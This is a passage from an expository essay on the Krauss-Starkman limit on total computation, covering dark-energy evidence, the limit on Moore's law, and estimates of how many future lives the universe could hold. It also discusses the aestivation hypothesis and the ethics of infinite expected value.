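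Supernovae are the weakest part of the evidence for changing dark energy. *Evolving dark energy after DESI* (Gialamas 2026) reports that removing 194 nearby supernovae from an analysis of DESI's first data release eliminated most of the preference for changing dark energy. Small calibration errors between nearby and distant supernovae could have produced much of the signal in that analysis. Such errors can't explain the 3.1σ preference that the second release gives without any supernovae.

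The best fits also imply strange physics. In them, w was below -1 in the past and is above it now, so the density of dark energy rose to a peak and then began to fall. Turner (2025), in *ΛCDM*, says this resembles neither a slowly changing field nor anything else he has seen, and stresses that a cosmological constant still fits the data well. According to García-García, Ferreira and Wolf (2026), in *The Status of Single Scalar Field Dark Energy*, the data barely distinguish quintessence, the simplest physical alternative, from a cosmological constant. However, a cosmological constant requires the three neutrino masses to add up to less than 0.048 electronvolts, whereas laboratory experiments put the sum above 0.058.

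Some astronomers have gone further and argued that the expansion is no longer accelerating. In 2025 Son and colleagues reported signs of this after correcting supernova brightnesses for the age of the stars that exploded. Lahav and Shah say that detailed analysis doesn't support such a large correction. They cite two 2026 papers, including *Still Accelerating* by Wiseman and colleagues, which found that the age of the host galaxies makes little difference to the results.

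Expert opinion remains divided. Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, quotes the astrophysicist Catherine Heymans as "very convinced" that the universe is expanding differently than expected. Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Dark Energy in the DESI Era*, call the evidence for changing dark energy "far from conclusive". Lahav and Shah, who belong to the DESI and Dark Energy Survey collaborations, use the Scottish verdict "Not Proven". That verdict seems about right, because the evidence is strong enough to leave the Krauss-Starkman limit unsettled but has weakened as the supernova data have improved.

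### What each future would do to the limit

If dark energy is a cosmological constant, the limit stays at around 10^120 erasures. It would keep that order of magnitude even if dark energy faded for a while and then levelled off well above zero. In the best fit of Gialamas's model, for example, dark energy settles at a little over half its present density, which would make the final horizon entropy about 1.8 times its value under a cosmological constant.

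If dark energy fades to zero, there is no limit of this kind. Lahav and Shah extend a typical changing-w fit into the future and find that matter dominates again in about 6 billion years, after which H falls towards zero and erasing a bit takes less and less energy. The supply of energy would grow too. In a universe dominated by matter, light can eventually reach any galaxy, and reworking Krauss and Starkman's collection scheme for this case shows that more than a quarter of the energy sent home arrives, however far it travels. Their 2000 argument that the supply is finite in every universe doesn't cover this scheme, because it dealt with machines that pull matter in or sweep up what passes them. New matter would also allow memory to grow. Broken clocks and accumulating errors would still be a problem.

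This forecast is much less certain than the fit it is based on. Cosmologists chose the formula for w to describe the past, and dark energy may not keep following it.

If dark energy turns negative, the expansion will eventually stop and reverse. Luu, Qiu and Tye (2025), in *The Lifespan of our Universe*, combine a light field with a negative cosmological constant. With their best-fit values, the universe stops growing in about 11 billion years, at 1.7 times its present scale, and collapses completely in about 20 billion. If Gialamas's model and its starting assumptions are right, the probability of eventual collapse is 93.8 per cent. Both studies used Dark Energy Survey supernova data from before the recalibration. Lahav and Shah conclude that the data don't favour a collapse.

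A collapse would make the limit far stricter. In Luu and colleagues' example, the microwave background never gets colder than about 1.6 kelvin, so the energy within reach would be enough for only about 10^91 or 10^92 erasures. Reversible computing could avoid the limit on erasures, but the time left before the collapse would still limit the number of operations. At the Margolus-Levitin rate, a computer with 3 × 10^68 joules could perform at most about 10^120 operations in 20 billion years. Dyson found in 1979 that it doesn't help for life to speed up as the universe heats, because even an infinite supply of energy would allow only a finite subjective lifetime.

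## What does the limit mean for the growth of computing and the value of the future?

Krauss and Starkman concluded from their figure that Moore's law can't continue for more than 600 years, whoever is building the computers. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every year. Later versions of the law put the doubling time at 18 months to two years, and people often use the term to mean the growth of computing power in general.

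Krauss and Starkman don't show how they got 600 years, but the calculation is easy to reconstruct. The limit of 1.35 × 10^120 bits is about 2^399, so a total that starts at one bit reaches it after 399 doublings. At 18 months per doubling, that takes about 599 years.

Computers had processed far more than one bit by 2004, so the deadline should be earlier. Lloyd made a deliberately high estimate of all the computing done in the two years or so before his paper. He assumed a billion computers, each running at a billion cycles a second with 100,000 operations per cycle, for 10^8 seconds, which gives 10^31 operations. Starting from that total, only 296 doublings remain, which would take 444 years.

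A current estimate gives almost the same answer. Gurses considers what the world's data centres could do with the power they used in 2025 if they were all as efficient as the supercomputer El Capitan. They could perform about 2 × 10^23 operations a second, or 7 × 10^30 a year, counting each bit of an answer as one operation. If the yearly amount doubles every 18 months, the running total reaches the limit in 443 years. Growth could well be slower, since Gurses cites findings that computations per joule doubled every 1.57 years between 1946 and 2009, but only about every 2.6 years since 2000. The total would take 766 years to reach the limit if computing as a whole doubled every 2.6 years, and 296 years if it doubled every year.

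The date when computing would reach the limit depends far more on the doubling time than on the size of the limit. Correcting Krauss and Starkman's energy calculation makes the limit about five times higher, which delays that date by three and a half years at 18 months per doubling. Even an error of a factor of a million would shift it by only 30 years.

Moore's law would fail long before any of these dates, for reasons unrelated to dark energy. By Gurses's figures, a civilization using 10^26 watts, roughly a quarter of the Sun's output, could erase at most 3.8 × 10^48 bits a second while radiating its heat into space at today's temperature. Computing that erases one bit per operation and doubles every 18 months would exceed that rate in about 126 years.

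Spreading to other stars wouldn't help for long, because the volume within reach grows at most as the cube of time. Ćirković and Radujkov, in *On the Maximal Quantity of Processed Information in the Physical Eschatological Context*, calculated that converting one solar mass entirely into energy would provide enough to process 7 × 10^69 bits at today's background temperature. Fewer than 200,000 stars lie within 220 light-years of the Sun, so even a civilization expanding at the speed of light would use up all their energy in about 220 years if the trend continued. Reversible computing could delay this, but the Margolus-Levitin bound ties its speed to energy too, so it can't sustain exponential growth forever either.

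The 600-year figure therefore illustrates well how quickly repeated doubling exhausts even an enormous quantity, but it is a poor forecast. It also applies only if the rate of computing keeps doubling. At a constant 2025 rate, 1.35 × 10^120 operations would take about 2 × 10^89 years.

### From bits to lives

The limit looks much less restrictive when converted into human lives. Dyson estimated that each moment of human experience takes 10^23 bits, so the limit allows about 10^97 moments. At one moment a second, that is 4 × 10^87 lives of 100 years each.

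Dyson's measure includes all the heat a human body gives off, and a simulated mind might give off much less. Suppose a brain emulation, a program that reproduces how a brain works, runs at 10^17 operations a second and each operation erases one bit. A 100-year life then takes 3 × 10^26 erasures, and the limit allows 4 × 10^93 such lives. If the computer were mostly reversible and erased only one bit per thousand operations, it could run a thousand times as many lives.

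These numbers are far larger than the usual estimates of how many people the future could hold. The best known estimate is from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003). He assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around our own, contains 10^13 stars, and that computers powered by each star could perform 10^42 operations a second. At 10^17 operations a second per brain, this is enough to simulate 10^38 people at a time. Each century of delay in settling the supercluster therefore loses about 10^38 lives. For readers who doubt that a computer could host a person, he also estimated 10^23 biological humans, at 10^10 per star.

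Newberry (2021), in *How many lives does the future hold?*, estimated how many lives we should expect, given that humanity may never leave Earth or may die out. If people stay on Earth for a million years, with 11 billion lives a century, the total is about 10^14. If they fill the Solar System for 2.5 billion years, with 2 × 10^19 lives a century, it is about 10^27. Newberry weighted these and larger scenarios by their probabilities and arrived at roughly 10^30. Newberry also reports Bostrom's figures from *Superintelligence* (2014) of at least 10^35 biological lives, or 10^58 if digital people count.

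Bostrom meant his figures as lower bounds on what is possible, and Newberry's is an average over what might happen. The Krauss-Starkman limit is an upper bound, so it should be higher than all of them. But it is 10^35 times the largest, and a gap that big needs some explanation.

### Where the gap comes from

Bostrom's 2003 figures are the easiest to analyze because their assumptions are explicit. If his computers run for 10 billion years, about the lifetime of a star like the Sun, they perform 3 × 10^72 operations, enough for 10^46 lives. The Krauss-Starkman limit is 4 × 10^47 times that number of operations.

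Bostrom took the figure of 10^42 operations a second from R. J. Bradbury. According to Gurses, Bradbury assumed 10^26 watts of starlight and 10^-16 joules per operation. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017) estimates that stars make up less than 1 per cent of a supercluster's mass, and that gas and dark matter make up nearly all the rest. The gap breaks down as follows.

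| Change to Bostrom's assumptions | Increase in computing |
|---|---|
| Convert the stars' whole mass into energy, instead of using their light | 6 × 10^3 |
| Use gas and dark matter as well as stars | 10^2 |
| Collect energy from up to half the horizon distance, instead of one supercluster | 2 × 10^5 |
| Improve the hardware to Landauer's minimum at room temperature | 3 × 10^4 |
| Give off heat at 2.7 kelvin instead of 300 | 10^2 |
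| Wait until the universe cools to the horizon temperature | 10^30 |

Lower temperature accounts for 32 of the roughly 48 powers of ten, and nearly all of that comes from waiting for the universe to cool. Reaching billions of light-years further adds only five powers of ten.

Ćirković and Radujkov's figure leads to about the same limit. At the horizon temperature, their 7 × 10^69 bits per solar mass becomes about 7 × 10^99, and multiplying that by the 2 × 10^20 solar masses that Krauss and Starkman's machines collect gives 1.4 × 10^120 bits. Ćirković and Radujkov only sketched this far-future case. They also warned that radiation from other sources, such as decaying protons and evaporating black holes, will probably keep the universe above the horizon temperature for far longer than the microwave background would.

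Their count includes only ordinary matter, because dark matter interacts so weakly that collecting it would be a huge engineering problem. Krauss and Starkman count all matter, about five-sixths of which is dark. If dark matter is unusable, Krauss and Starkman's limit falls to about 2 × 10^119.

The two lines of work have developed largely apart. *Astronomical Waste* came out a year before *Universal Limits on Computation* and doesn't cite Krauss and Starkman's earlier article on the fate of life. Bostrom cited a 2002 paper by Ćirković, which put the loss from delay at 10^46 lives or more a century, but he set that figure aside because it assumed that a civilization could use all the lost entropy, which no known technology comes close to doing. But Ćirković and Radujkov cite Krauss and Starkman's 2000 article, and Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković cite Krauss and Starkman's criticism of Dyson.

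### Waiting for a colder universe

If most of the possible computing depends on low temperatures, a civilization that wants to compute as much as possible should apparently save its energy until the universe is colder. Sandberg and colleagues used this idea to explain why we see no aliens. They suggest that older civilizations may already have spread through space and now be "aestivating", as some animals do when they sleep through a hot summer. Waiting would allow up to 10^30 times as much computing. With that gain, the mass of the Earth could power more computing than burning the entire observable universe could today.

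Sandberg and colleagues estimate that the universe will take about 1.4 trillion years to cool to the horizon temperature, but they think it might make sense to start computing after about 270 billion years, when the temperature reaches 10^-8 kelvin. Below that, stored bits flip mainly through quantum tunnelling, which further cooling doesn't prevent.

Very cold computers also have trouble getting rid of heat. At around 10^-30 kelvin, a civilization 50 megaparsecs in radius would need about 10^17 years to radiate away the heat from a single erasure. One emulated life, with its 3 × 10^26 erasures, would take more than 10^43 years. Its owner wouldn't notice, but the hardware would have to survive. Sandberg and colleagues work out three schedules for using up the ordinary matter of one supercluster:

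- If protons decay after 10^33 years, the civilization has to finish before then. It runs at 7.6 × 10^-6 kelvin and achieves 10^80 erasures. (Their own energy and temperature figures give about 2 × 10^90, so the printed exponent is probably a mistake.)
- At 10^-8 kelvin it runs for 5.7 × 10^44 years and achieves 10^93 erasures.
- Close to 10^-30 kelvin it achieves 10^115, with the 10^17-year pause after each one.

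By the emulation measure, the second schedule gives 3 × 10^66 lives and the third gives 3 × 10^88. So even with the same amount of matter, the number of lives depends enormously on how long machines can last.

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, objected that waiting for the sky to cool isn't necessary, at least for now. Any matter that hasn't reached equilibrium can absorb the entropy from erased bits, just as the cold sky can. For example, two bodies at different temperatures can drive an engine that clears a computer's memory until their temperatures are equal. Waiting doesn't increase the number of bits this can erase, because that number depends only on how far the bodies are from equilibrium, not on the temperature of the sky.

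Today's universe is full of matter that is far from equilibrium. Bennett and colleagues conclude that a civilization has no reason to wait until it controls all the matter it can reach and has brought that matter to a uniform temperature. They do accept that waiting pays after that. If what remains is a store of matter at temperature T_R with constant heat capacity C, and the sky is at temperature T, it can erase

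N = (C/k ln 2) × [T_R/T − 1 − ln(T_R/T)]

bits. For matter at 300 kelvin, the bracket is about 100 under today's sky and 10^32 at the horizon temperature. A civilization that keeps using small temperature differences as the sky cools gets almost nothing after its first round, so it should wait and do everything at the end.

The objection seriously weakens the explanation of why we see no aliens, since it implies they have plenty to do now. It weakens the Krauss-Starkman limit much less, because the 10^30 gain comes from the final stage, when a civilization gives off heat to the sky, and both sides agree that waiting helps at that stage. Bennett and colleagues add that nobody has checked whether the gain would hold in a realistic universe, where the background radiation becomes so thin that exchanging heat with it takes longer and longer.

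### Does the size of the future change what to do now?

Bostrom's main conclusion was that someone who wants as many good lives as possible should put reducing the risk of extinction ahead of speeding up technology. Each second of delay loses many potential lives, but because galaxies last for billions of years, that is only a tiny fraction of the future, while extinction loses all of it. He calculated that cutting the risk of extinction, or of a comparable permanent disaster, by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

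Krauss and Starkman's assumptions support the same conclusion. Expansion takes about 47 million years to carry 1 per cent of the usable matter out of reach. The total number of lives cancels out of this comparison, so it doesn't matter whether the future could hold 10^46 lives or 10^93. Stars also waste little by shining. Sandberg and colleagues estimate that a typical star radiates only about 0.07 per cent of its mass over its lifetime.

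The total does matter when we compare securing future lives with helping people alive today, because even a finite total, if it is this large, lets tiny probabilities dominate the calculation. With 4 × 10^93 lives at stake, a 10^-80 chance of securing them is worth 4 × 10^13 lives in expectation, thousands of times the present population.

One reply is that most of this future is very unlikely to happen. To have an even chance of surviving for 1.4 trillion years, a civilization would need an average extinction risk of no more than about 5 × 10^-13 a year. Another reply is that creating extra people is not a benefit. Bostrom considers a version of utilitarianism that gives priority to people who exist now or will exist anyway. On that view, speed matters as well as safety, because people alive today have to survive long enough to enjoy the results.

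### If the limit might not hold

A finite limit on computation keeps the total value of the future finite, as long as each life has finite value. Without a limit, an action that gives life any chance of lasting forever could have infinite expected value. In a footnote, Bostrom mentions the possibility of affecting infinitely many people, but he leaves it out of his argument.

The limit keeps the expected value of the future finite only if it is certain to hold. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that it holds and the future contains 4 × 10^93 lives, and a 10 per cent chance that dark energy fades away and life continues forever. The expected number of lives is 0.9 × 4 × 10^93 plus 0.1 times infinity, which is infinite. It would still be infinite if the 10 per cent were one in a trillion. A policy that gives humanity a 1 per cent chance of lasting forever then has the same infinite expected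 value as one that gives it a 50 per cent chance, so we can't use expected value to justify preferring the second.

There are several ways to respond:

- **Compare the probabilities of infinite outcomes directly.** This sensibly prefers 50 per cent to 1 per cent. But it makes every finite outcome irrelevant except as a tie-breaker, including all 10^93 lives under the limit, and it gives no clear answer if the future could also contain infinite suffering.
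- **Ignore very small probabilities.** This may be reasonable for far-fetched ideas, but the evidence on dark energy is too unsettled to treat a fading future as one of them.
- **Assume that some risk of extinction always remains.** If the risk per century never falls below some fixed level, the expected length of the future is finite even in a universe that could support life forever. But this needs certainty too, since any chance that the risk falls quickly enough towards zero brings the infinity back.
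- **Count each distinct life only once.** Finite memory allows only finitely many different lives, so the total is finite if exact repeats add no value. This fails if dark energy fades to zero and memory can keep growing.
- **Discount the future.** Even 0.1 per cent a year would keep the total finite if growth were no faster than the speed of light allows. It would also make anything a trillion years away practically worthless, and nearly all the computing under the Krauss-Starkman limit happens later than that.
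- **Put an upper bound on value itself**, so that extra lives add less and less. This guarantees a finite answer whatever the physics turns out to be, but it implies that beyond some point, saving another trillion lives hardly matters.

The last two don't need the Krauss-Starkman limit. The others either leave infinite values in place or rely on further assumptions about the future. So the limit alone can't solve the problem of infinite value.

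### Does value depend on bits?

A limit on bits is a limit on value only if everything valuable requires processing information. Krauss and Starkman say only that their figure limits the future of consciousness if consciousness involves information processing. Sandberg and colleagues make the weaker assumption that information processing is a good measure of how much a civilization could get of whatever it ultimately wants. That is plausible for happiness or knowledge, but less so for someone who values an untouched galaxy, because turning it into a computer would make it less valuable to them.

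The figure also limits only what one observer can compute. That limit matters if a civilization's value depends on its parts staying in touch, for instance to share knowledge. If happy lives are just as good when they are cut off from each other, the civilization can send out settlers who never report back. Sandberg and colleagues estimate that settlers travelling at 99 per cent of the speed of light could reach 2.3 × 10^52 kilograms of matter, nearly 60 times the amount that Krauss and Starkman's machines could send home. If the settlers used this matter where they found it, at the horizon temperature, it would be enough for about 8 × 10^121 erasures, spread over settlements that would eventually be unable to contact one another.
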